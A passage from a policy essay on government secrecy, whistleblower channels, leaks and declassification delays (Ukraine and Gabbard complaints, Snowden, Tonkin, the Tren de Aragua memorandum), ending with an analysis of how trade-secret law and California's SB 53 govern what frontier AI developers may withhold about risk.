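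Maguire asked the Justice Department for advice instead. Its opinion, *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), holds that he had no duty to send the complaint to Congress, because a president's conversation with a foreign leader was not part of "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. Maguire could therefore withhold the complaint without anyone disputing that it was credible. The complainant had no clear right to approach the committees directly either, because that right covered complaints the inspector general had failed to pass on, and Atkinson had passed this one on.

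On September 9 Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its subject. In Pozen's terms, this turned a deep secret into a shallow one, because legislators now knew what to demand. The House committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena, newspapers reported that the complaint concerned Ukraine, and the Senate unanimously called for its release. The committees received it on September 25, 44 days after the employee had filed it, though the statute allowed no more than 21.

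The White House also published its record of the call, which confirmed that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into Biden. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump fired Atkinson two months later. Trump's supporters had meanwhile publicised the name of a man they believed to be the complainant, and a senator read it aloud on the Senate floor.

Two laws passed in 2022 addressed the legal dispute. One gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The other removed the requirement that complaints to the intelligence community's inspector general involve a matter under the director's authority. These changes would make it harder for a future director to repeat Maguire's refusal. But the reported problem must still relate to an intelligence activity, so another inspector general might reject a complaint like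 this one.

### The complaint about Gabbard

An agency head can still delay a complaint, as happened with a complaint about Gabbard herself. On May 21, 2025, an intelligence employee alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. The report concerned an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed someone close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The complainant's lawyer said Gabbard had taken a paper copy of the report to the White House chief of staff and kept its details out of normal distribution.

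Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true. In June she found the first allegation not credible and said she could not assess the second. The complainant then decided to go directly to the committees, which required security instructions from Gabbard's office. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office asked for the instructions at least monthly. Officials blamed the delay on the complexity of the classification. Gabbard said in December that she had been unaware of the problem.

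She approved sharing the complaint with the Gang of Eight, a small group of legislators, on January 30, 2026, more than eight months after the employee had filed it. They could read it but not keep it. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the redactions were too heavy for him to judge whether the complaint was credible. Rick Crawford, the House committee's Republican chairman, said he agreed with Johnson that it was not credible, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. But Johnson had found only one of the two allegations not credible.

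The delay is a serious fault even though the complaint may well have been weak. The committees should judge its strength for themselves, and the person accused controlled their access to it. The conflict-of-interest rule is little help when the director is accused, since it sends complaints about other agency heads to the director.

### Removing inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet agencies. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice of such a removal and a detailed reason specific to each case.

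Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, as Law & Crime reported, but she refused to reinstate them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* explains that she saw little point because Trump could give notice and remove them again after 30 days. She postponed their claim for back pay until the Supreme Court decided a related case about the Federal Trade Commission.

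The Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026, that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling does not obviously settle the inspectors' claim, because they accept that a president may remove them for reasons short of misconduct but argue that he must first tell Congress his reasons. In July Reyes ordered both sides to prepare for further motions, and the case remained open.

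The dismissals also affected intelligence oversight. One of the plaintiffs, Robert Storch, was inspector general of the Defense Department, and the inspectors at the National Security Agency and three other defence intelligence agencies act as that office's designees for urgent concerns. By 2026 the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies was Christopher Fox, a former aide to Gabbard. Fox kept asking for the security instructions in the case against her, but he also said he would probably not have classed the complaint as urgent, and a complainant might reasonably doubt his impartiality.

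A study described by Newhouse (2026) in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* found that the average inspector general's office in the cabinet departments had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, describe cancelled reports and deleted web pages. These articles do not measure conditions at the CIA, but the CIA's inspector general serves under a president who has dismissed other inspectors general without the notice the law requires.

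### Resigning

Officials can force a change by threatening to resign, without disclosing anything. In March 2004 the White House continued part of its warrantless surveillance after the Justice Department had refused to approve it. Acting Attorney General James Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign, and President Bush then agreed to changes. Rockefeller's letter eight months earlier had led to no changes, probably because one senator's private objection was much less likely to embarrass the president than the resignations were. Comey described the episode publicly in 2007.

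A resignation letter can also help later reviewers see what to investigate. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior lawyer at the British Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she thought the invasion of Iraq was illegal. The government released her letter two years later but removed a passage. Channel 4 News obtained the passage, in which she wrote that the attorney general had changed his view of the war's legality shortly before the war began.

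Kent, by then director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned over the war with Iran on March 17, 2026, the day before the Senate hearing where Gabbard declined to say whether the threat was imminent. CBS News' *Top Trump counterterrorism official Joe Kent resigns over Iran* reported that he wrote that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation" and that the United States had started the war under pressure from Israel and its American lobby. The White House replied that Trump had "strong and compelling evidence" that Iran was going to attack first.

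Kent's objection carries some weight because of his position and because he was criticising a president he had served loyally. But his letter included no intelligence to support his claim about the threat or his allegation about Israel. His earlier pressure on the Venezuela analysts also makes him a poor witness on the honest use of intelligence. Outsiders had to choose between two officials' conclusions without evidence for either.

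### The telephone records disclosed in 2013

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew from his work on the intelligence committee that the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so.

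That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency, gave journalists a secret order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone had said.

Snowden said he had raised concerns with colleagues and superiors. The agency said it could find only one email from him, in which he asked about legal authorities. The urgent concern procedure would probably have done little for him. The surveillance court had approved the programme and the intelligence committees knew about it, so an inspector general could have treated his complaint as a disagreement about policy. Passing the complaint to the committees would have been of little use, because they already knew and could not or would not tell anyone else.

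Publication allowed people to challenge the programme in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a suit over a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now point to the published order. In December 2013 two trial judges disagreed about whether the telephone programme was constitutional. In May 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it, because the law covered only records "relevant" to an investigation and that could not include records of nearly everyone's calls. Congress ended the bulk collection the next month and left the records with the telephone companies.

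The disclosure also exposed the programme's secret justification to scrutiny. Officials had said that the agency's surveillance helped stop more than 50 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that could read the classified files, reported in January 2014 that it knew of no case in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The government's best example was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to Somali militants. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2020, but wrote that any impression officials may have given that the programme was important to his case was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record".

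Prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. He went to Russia, which made him a citizen in 2022. He had also taken many documents about foreign intelligence and military matters, and the House Intelligence Committee said in 2016 that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. The rulings on telephone records vindicate his disclosure about those records but do not justify his other disclosures.

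The Ukraine complainant faced no charges, and the complaint contributed to an impeachment, but the official procedure had been failing until Atkinson alerted Congress and the press took up the story. Snowden's disclosure changed the law on a programme that the official overseers had accepted for years, but it did far more harm than the Ukraine complaint, to Snowden himself and possibly to legitimate intelligence work.

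### Why governments tolerate some leaks

Prosecutions like Snowden's are unusual. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, asked how often leak investigations succeeded, and learned that agencies had referred 153 cases to the Justice Department in four years without an indictment. Leakers are hard to identify, but Pozen argues in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that the executive branch also tolerates leaks, largely because it benefits from them.

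Officials often plant secret information in the press to promote a policy, test reactions or send a message abroad. If the government punished every unapproved leak, readers would know that any secret in a newspaper had official approval and discount it as propaganda. So it has to leave some unapproved leaks unpunished for the planted ones to be believable. Pozen adds that leaks reassure Congress and the public that they will hear about the worst abuses, which reduces the demand for stricter oversight.

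His argument explains why leaks continue, but it gives citizens little reason to trust them. Rockefeller's complaint about selective declassification applies equally to planted leaks, which can be accurate and still mislead readers. Sagar raises the related objection in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that readers cannot judge an anonymous source's motives.

In July 2003 Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, discussed the Iraq estimate with the reporter Judith Miller while it was still secret. Prosecutors in a later case against him wrote that Bush had authorised the disclosure, and that Libby understood he was to describe Iraq's attempt to obtain uranium as one of the estimate's key judgments, which it was not. If an analyst had given Miller the State Department's dissent from the same document that week, the analyst could have gone to prison.

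## Opening the record afterwards

A leak usually shows readers only what the source chose to reveal, while an official release lets them read the document itself, though often many years later and with passages removed.

### How a document loses its classification

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets most of the timetable for declassification. An official who classifies a document must choose a date or event that will end the secrecy. If the official cannot name one, the default is 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information.

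The 25-year rule automatically declassifies records with permanent historical value, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agency heads may exempt specific information in nine categories, including the identities of human sources, details that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, codebreaking, war plans still in force, and material that would seriously harm relations with a foreign government. Most exempted records must open after 50 years, but the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75. An appeals panel can approve exemptions beyond 75 years, although the White House presented the order as the first to establish that no record may remain classified indefinitely.

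Agencies have often missed these deadlines. David (2013) describes how the automatic programme, which began in 1995, failed to open many high-level records by its original deadline or by later ones. The 2009 order postponed one deadline again. Delays occur partly because a document may contain secrets from several agencies, each of which may want to review it. The order created a National Declassification Center so that the agencies' reviewers could work together.

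People who want a specific document reviewed earlier can request a mandatory declassification review. The agency must re-examine the document if the request describes it well enough for staff to find it. The agency can decline if it reviewed the same document within the past two years. The procedure does not cover papers that originated with the sitting president or White House staff.

The other route is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets a requester sue an agency that withholds records. Agencies resisting a request for secret records usually cite the act's first exemption, for properly classified information, or its third, for information that another statute protects. Judges usually defer to the agency, even when the records concern conduct that may have been illegal. *Illegal Secrets* (Condon, 2014) describes a case in which a federal appeals court let the CIA withhold documents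 about waterboarding because waterboarding was an "intelligence method", whether or not it was lawful.

That result is hard to reconcile with the executive order's ban on classifying information to conceal a violation of law. But the ban concerns officials' motives, and a document about an illegal programme may also contain real secrets. Condon proposes that once a programme is shown to be illegal, the government should have to disclose the information except in the most pressing cases. This would help most with programmes that a court or an inquiry has already condemned, because in other cases people often need the documents to show that the conduct was illegal.

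### Who can overrule an agency

Several people outside an agency can reverse its decision to keep something secret:

- The director of national intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the director must first consult the head of the agency that produced it, but does not need that person's consent.
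- The head of the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the classification system, can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order.
- The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, made up of senior officials from several departments, hears appeals from people whose review requests have failed. It can also reject an agency's proposal to keep records secret past 25 years.
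- A federal judge can order disclosure in a freedom-of-information suit.

An agency head can appeal to the president against a decision by the oversight office or the panel, and the information stays secret while the appeal is pending. So everyone on the list except the judge answers to the president, and the documents may be about the president's own decisions.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to a 1958 US intelligence estimate, the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles by about 1960 and 500 by about 1962. These figures were based on what Soviet industry could achieve, since nobody had seen such a force. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind, and the "missile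 gap" became an issue in the 1960 election.

Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding deployed long-range missiles. He did not publish the evidence because the flights violated Soviet airspace, and admitting to them would have pressured Soviet leaders to respond. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot.

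In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a secret satellite programme. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, but analysts needed more missions to search the places where missiles might be. In June 1961 they estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. On September 21 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which was probably still too high.

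By then Kennedy was president. Secrecy about the photographs only partly explains why nobody had corrected the claim before the election. The secret estimates were also wrong in 1960. One from February of that year forecast 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, so publishing it would have helped Kennedy's argument. Eisenhower had better grounds for doubt than the estimate suggested, but the U-2 had covered too little of the Soviet Union to prove him right.

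Eisenhower also had an obvious political interest in denying the missile gap. In January 1961 he told Congress that it showed every sign of being a fiction, but listeners who distrusted him had no evidence to change their minds. In October Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. This was more believable because it contradicted what his own president had said as a candidate. But Gilpatric still gave only the conclusion, and the government did not declassify the Corona satellite photographs until 1995.

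### The Gulf of Tonkin

On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. The commander at the scene soon cabled that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and recommended a full review before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that day. On August 7 Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against.

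Intercepted North Vietnamese messages were the strongest evidence for the second attack, and the public could not see them. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reopened the question in 1968, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara relied on the intercepts to defend the administration's account.

Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later reviewed the agency's intercepts from those days. In an article written around 2001 for its classified journal, he concluded that "no attack happened that night". North Vietnamese sailors had been salvaging boats damaged on August 2. Hanyok found that the agency's summaries left out nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts, and that staff had misdated or mistranslated others. One crucial report combined separate messages into what looked like an account of a battle. He described the summaries as deliberately skewed but did not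 find that the White House had ordered this. In his view, the staff believed the attack had happened and explained away contrary evidence.

His findings suggest that Johnson and McNamara's own intelligence agency gave them a misleading account and so shares responsibility with them. The two men had also chosen not to wait for the review that the commander recommended. Senators reading the summaries in 1968 could not have known that the account was misleading. They would have needed the original intercepts and someone able to translate them.

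The agency released Hanyok's article in late 2005. A month earlier, the New York Times had reported that agency historians had been seeking its release since 2002, and that senior officials had held it back partly because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. The agency said it had delayed the release to publish related documents at the same time. If the newspaper was right, officials withheld the article partly for a reason that the classification rules forbid. By 2005 Johnson had been dead for more than thirty years, and McNamara and many historians had already accepted that the second attack never took place.

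### The Venezuelan gang memorandum

The US government released its secret assessment of the gang Tren de Aragua much faster, while the president who had contradicted it was still in office. President Trump declared in the White House proclamation *Invocation of the Alien Enemies Act* (2025), signed on March 14, that the gang was conducting irregular warfare against the United States "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime in Venezuela". His argument depended on the gang's connection to Venezuela's government because the 1798 act requires a declared war, or an invasion or incursion by a foreign nation or government.

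The intelligence agencies had already considered that connection. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request* reports that a senior White House aide asked for an assessment in late January. Savage, Barnes and Haberman of the New York Times date the first version to February 26, more than two weeks before the proclamation. That version contradicted the claim Trump then made. The National Intelligence Council reached broadly the same conclusion in its memorandum of April 7, which it wrote after Joe Kent had pressed it to reconsider.

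The released memorandum, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), gives reasons for its conclusion. Venezuela's security services regarded the gang as a threat and had fought armed battles with it. Directing the gang would have required coordination and money that the intelligence agencies expected to detect but had not detected. The memorandum also describes the gang as a loose set of small local cells, which the Council thought highly unlikely to coordinate migrant smuggling on a large scale.

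The FBI accepted the main assessment but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies. FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump’s Immigration Argument* quotes an official in the intelligence director's office who considered the FBI's information better because it came from domestic investigations. Most other agencies did not believe reports that the regime was directing or enabling the gang's migration. Some of those reports came from detainees who might have hoped for lighter punishment. The FBI's view gives the proclamation some support, but involvement by some officials is a weaker claim than direction by the regime.

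The public learned of the assessment in stages. The New York Times described the February version on March 20, and the next day the Justice Department opened a leak investigation and called the article inaccurate. After the Washington Post reported on the April version, Gabbard said that leakers had twisted it "to convey the exact opposite finding". The released text showed that the Post had described the assessment correctly.

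Outsiders learned from these reports that there was a document to request. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FOIA win by FPF undermines new DOJ policy on journalists and sources* (2025) explains that the group wanted to check whether the leak was dangerous enough to justify criminal investigations and weaker protections for journalists. Gabbard's office released the redacted memorandum on May 5, 28 days after its date. Under the automatic rule, it could have stayed secret until the end of 2050. Officials may have had their own reasons for acting so quickly. Davis, a newsletter writer summarising a New York Times article, says that Kent himself pushed for publication, perhaps without thinking through the consequences.

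The release had less effect in court than one might expect. A federal judge in Texas had ruled against the proclamation on May 1, four days before the memorandum came out, because he thought the gang's activities did not fit the words of the statute. An appeals court panel also ruled against the government that September, but the full court set that decision aside. *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* (Varona, 2026) reports that the full court dismissed the case as moot on August 13, 2026, because the government had deported the three plaintiffs under other laws. *Corte frena desafío a la ley que Trump invocó para deportar inmigrantes* (La Opinión, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer as saying that a Supreme Court order restricting removals under the act remained in force.

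The law professor Vladeck argues in *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?* that the government avoided a ruling it expected to lose. He knows of no removals under the act since the flights of March 2025, and gives much of the credit to the Supreme Court's orders that April. Both the flights and the orders came before the memorandum was released, so the memorandum did more to discredit the president's stated reason than to stop the policy.

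### How long disclosure took

The table measures each delay from the event in which the government used or withheld the evidence.

| Evidence | Event | Disclosure | Delay | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites | First film recovered, August 1960 | February 1995 | 34 years | The 1960 election |
| Tonkin intercepts and Hanyok's study | Air strikes, August 1964 | Late 2005 | 41 years | The Vietnam War |
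| *Reynolds* accident report | Air Force refusal, 1950 | Found online in 2000 | 50 years | The 1953 ruling and settlement |
| Iraq estimate, key judgments | Issued October 2002 | July 2003 | 9 months | The invasion |
| Iraq estimate, most of the text | Issued October 2002 | Early 2015 | 12 years | Bush's two terms |
| Tren de Aragua memorandum | Proclamation, March 14, 2025 | May 5, 2025 | 52 days | The first deportation flights |

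These cases are well known, so they cannot establish a typical delay. The shorter delays followed intense public argument about a document that people already knew existed, and a deep secret would not have attracted the same pressure.

### Whether officials behave better because records will open

A 25-year delay is longer than most political careers. A senior official who makes a bad decision at 60 will be 85 when the record opens, and will probably worry more about press coverage in the next month than about that eventual disclosure. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) lists five features that make a secret legal rule more or less objectionable, including how long it is expected to stay secret, how directly it affects the public, and how many people know of it.

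It is too early to say much about the automatic rule's effect on conduct. The officials who handled the missile estimates and the Tonkin intercepts worked decades before the rule began in 1995. Records created that year were not due to open until the end of 2020, so few decisions made under the rule have reached their deadline. Many documents about the Iraq war are due to open in 2027 and 2028, unless agencies exempt them.

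Some officials who feared exposure tried to change the record instead of the decision. Poindexter destroyed the Iran finding because it would embarrass the president. Kent wanted analysts to rewrite their memorandum so that nobody could use it against Trump or Gabbard. CSIS allows that Kent may have had a more innocent reason, wanting the analysts to consider new interviews with detained migrants, but his stated concern about how others might use the document makes that hard to accept as the whole explanation. The expectation of disclosure restrains officials better when several people hold copies of the record, and when its writers can refuse to change it.

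### Releasing only the helpful parts

Rockefeller's complaint about selective releases before the Iraq war also applies to the evidence about Tren de Aragua. While the agencies' joint memorandum on the gang was still secret, an unnamed senior official gave Fox News parts of an FBI report predicting that Venezuelan officials would probably use gang members to attack Maduro's critics in the United States. Trump cited the FBI's view in a speech six days later. According to FactCheck.org, the official described those parts as unclassified, so sharing them may not have broken any rule. But the public could not yet read the joint memorandum, in which most of the agencies rejected much of the FBI's evidence.

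Condon argues that selective releases of this kind are one reason public knowledge of a secret programme often fails to make anyone accountable for it. People can discuss the programme, but mainly with facts chosen by those who run it. The rules do little to prevent this, because they limit what officials may hide but contain almost nothing about balance in what they release. A president can also let someone he trusts choose what to release. DiMolfetta reported in July 2026 that Trump had given Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, that freedom, and that former officials feared for intelligence sources and foreign relationships as a result (*Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, 2026).

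Outsiders can ask for the rest of any document that officials quote, and for other assessments of the same question. In the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that the government had relied heavily on the FBI's assessment in its appeal without submitting the contrary one. They asked the court to add the released memorandum to the record. The government opposed the request, although its own intelligence office had already published the document.

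## How trade secrets differ from state secrets for AI developers

Declassification rules apply to government records, but an AI developer's unpublished test results usually belong to the company, which protects them as trade secrets. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The definition of a trade secret covers much of what a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) might cite to justify a decision. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) lists examples including training data, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work. He adds that even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could qualify. So a company might claim trade secrecy for a test showing that its model can carry out cyberattacks.

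A result that is only embarrassing should not qualify as a trade secret, because competitors would gain nothing from it. But the company first decides for itself whether a result qualifies, and often nobody checks that decision unless the question reaches a court.

Evidence about competitors is harder to classify. If a developer says it must release a model quickly because a rival is close behind, its proof may be the rival's trade secret. Publishing that proof, or explaining how the developer obtained it, could then lead to a lawsuit.

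The table compares the two kinds of secret under US federal law.

| | Trade secret | State secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares it | The owner, without asking anyone | An official with authority to classify; in a lawsuit, the head of the department |
| What the holder must show | The information is secret, has value for that reason, and the owner protects it | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security |
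| How long it lasts | As long as it stays secret and valuable | Usually up to 25 years, with exemptions for 50 or 75 years and sometimes longer |
| Who may see it | Anyone the owner chooses, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and officials or litigants with a legal right to it | People with a clearance and a need to know, and the intelligence committees |
| Whether a court balances secrecy against need | Yes | No, once the judge accepts the privilege |
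| Penalty for disclosure | Damages and court orders; for theft, up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if it benefits a foreign government | Up to 10 years in prison for each of the offences prosecutors usually charge in leak cases |
| Protection for someone reporting wrongdoing | Immunity for confidential reports to officials or a lawyer | Official channels to inspectors general and the intelligence committees |

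A court can obtain a trade secret more easily than a state secret. But no legislative committee routinely reads companies' secrets as the intelligence committees read the CIA's, and no general rule requires companies to disclose their secrets after a set number of years. A company can also destroy its records unless another law requires it to keep them.

### Reading a trade secret in a lawsuit

American courts do not recognise an absolute privilege for trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold one from an opponent has to show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosure might cause harm. The opponent must then show that the evidence is relevant and necessary, and the judge weighs that need against the harm. Under *Reynolds*, judges cannot weigh need against harm in this way for state secrets.

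A judge who orders disclosure usually issues a protective order, which limits who may read the material and what they may do with it. A common version lets the other side's outside lawyers and experts, but not its executives, read a document. Those lawyers cannot discuss the document with their client, much like defence lawyers with security clearance in a criminal trial.

In 2024, OpenAI and authors suing it for copyright infringement agreed that the authors' representatives could inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. This allowed OpenAI to protect the data from competitors while giving its opponents in the lawsuit access to it.

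A protective order helps only someone who is already in a lawsuit. A person who merely fears that a model is dangerous has rarely suffered the kind of injury that lets them sue. These orders also often require the parties to return or destroy confidential documents after the case, so several lawyers can see a trade secret without the public learning anything about it.

### When a government may publish a trade secret

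A legislature could require AI developers to publish their test results. The main constitutional limit on such a law comes from a lawsuit Monsanto brought over pesticide data. The company had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products. It sued over a 1978 law that let the agency publish such data even if this revealed trade secrets.

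In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret recognised by state law is property. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay compensation if it takes private property for public use. Whether publication amounted to a taking depended largely on what the government had promised when it received the data:

- Before October 22, 1972, the statute did not say whether the agency could publish safety data. Monsanto had no express promise of secrecy, so publication would not be a taking.
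- From then until September 30, 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute guaranteed their confidentiality. Publishing those data could be a taking.
- After that, Monsanto knew that the agency might publish what it submitted. By applying for a registration anyway, it accepted the condition.

The Court set aside a trial judge's order blocking the law, rather than striking down part of the law as Hattingh writes. Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government if it had lost property. The decision therefore lets the government break a promise of secrecy if it pays, although compensation for a leading AI developer's most valuable methods could be enormous.

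The ruling also gives legislators a reason to set the terms of secrecy early. If a state's first AI laws protect every trade secret, developers can later argue that they invested expecting secrecy. Hattingh points to a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court blocked a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court thought the country's legal tradition had given the companies reason to expect secrecy, even though nobody had expressly promised it.

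He proposes that AI laws forbid trade secret redactions where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk. A similar exception in Oregon has survived a challenge so far. The state requires drug manufacturers to explain large price increases, and it may publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), all three judges rejected the claim that any use of this exception would be an unconstitutional taking. One judge dissented on free speech but agreed on the takings claim, because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception. Inverse Condemnation, a property law blog, explains that the court followed *Monsanto* in weighing several factors rather than treating disclosure as automatically a taking. The manufacturers' association, PhRMA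 (2026), petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision.

In Oregon, manufacturers had made more than 10,500 trade secret claims by December 2023, according to the association. By the time the court ruled, the state had published none of the information. Some of the claims may well have been sound, but an exception that officials never use does little to discourage weak ones. Hattingh's other proposal is therefore at least as important. He wants developers to send their redactions to the state attorney general, who could challenge them. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges, and members of the public can petition for one.

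### What California lets developers withhold

California adopted neither proposal in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, known as SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act applies to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing certain things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

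The larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

Developers must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. These descriptions could become as uninformative as the government practice of citing a paragraph of the classification order. The act doesn't specify how much detail they need, and it doesn't require an official to check them. Developers can also avoid part of the duty by leaving details out of their assessment summaries, since the act requires only summaries and such omissions are not redactions.

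The developer must keep the redacted information for five years, which preserves useful evidence for investigators. The act does not require the developer to publish the information after that. It also gives no official an express right to demand the full text, so the attorney general would presumably have to use general investigative powers or sue. The developer may lawfully delete the information once the five years end, so anyone who suspects an improper redaction needs to act before then.

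The state receives some information that the public does not. The larger developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets, but the act has no similar provision for the summaries.

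Martinez (2025) points out that developers may redact only the documents they publish. A report to the state might therefore include information that a developer promised a supplier or outside tester to keep secret. The risk seems modest, because the office must restrict access to reports about internal use and companies can write an exception for legal duties into future contracts. Still, companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025).

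*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the act relies on companies to disclose their evidence and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. For redactions, the act relies much more on trust than on verification. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI systems.

### The ban on misleading statements

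SB 53 goes further than the law on state secrets by penalizing misleading statements. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Larger developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whereas none of the officials who overstated the intelligence on Iraq faced a comparable penalty.

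The ban could cover a statement that is literally true but leaves out a contrary result, as the CIA's public paper on Iraq left out most of the dissent. But the attorney general would need the unpublished results to prove a violation, and the act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who accurately repeated a flawed internal report would probably have a defence, just as some of President Bush's false statements matched the intelligence he had. That defence would be weaker if the executive had ignored a warning from the company's own testers.

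The penalty clause covers only developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller frontier developer is subject to the ban but not the fine. The ban also may not cover claims about competitors. A company that exaggerates a rival's progress to justify a hurried release has said nothing false about its own models, although the attorney general might argue that it misled the public about how it manages risk.

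### What protects staff who report a problem

An employee is often the only person who knows that a published summary omits a bad result. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives anyone immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. It does not cover telling a journalist or excuse breaking into a computer to get the information.

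The immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law, and AI has few safety laws. A model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no rule, and an employee who reported only the danger could not be sure of the immunity. The immunity also does not stop a company from dismissing an employee who makes a report.

Contracts can also discourage people from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity, and it released former employees from most of those terms.

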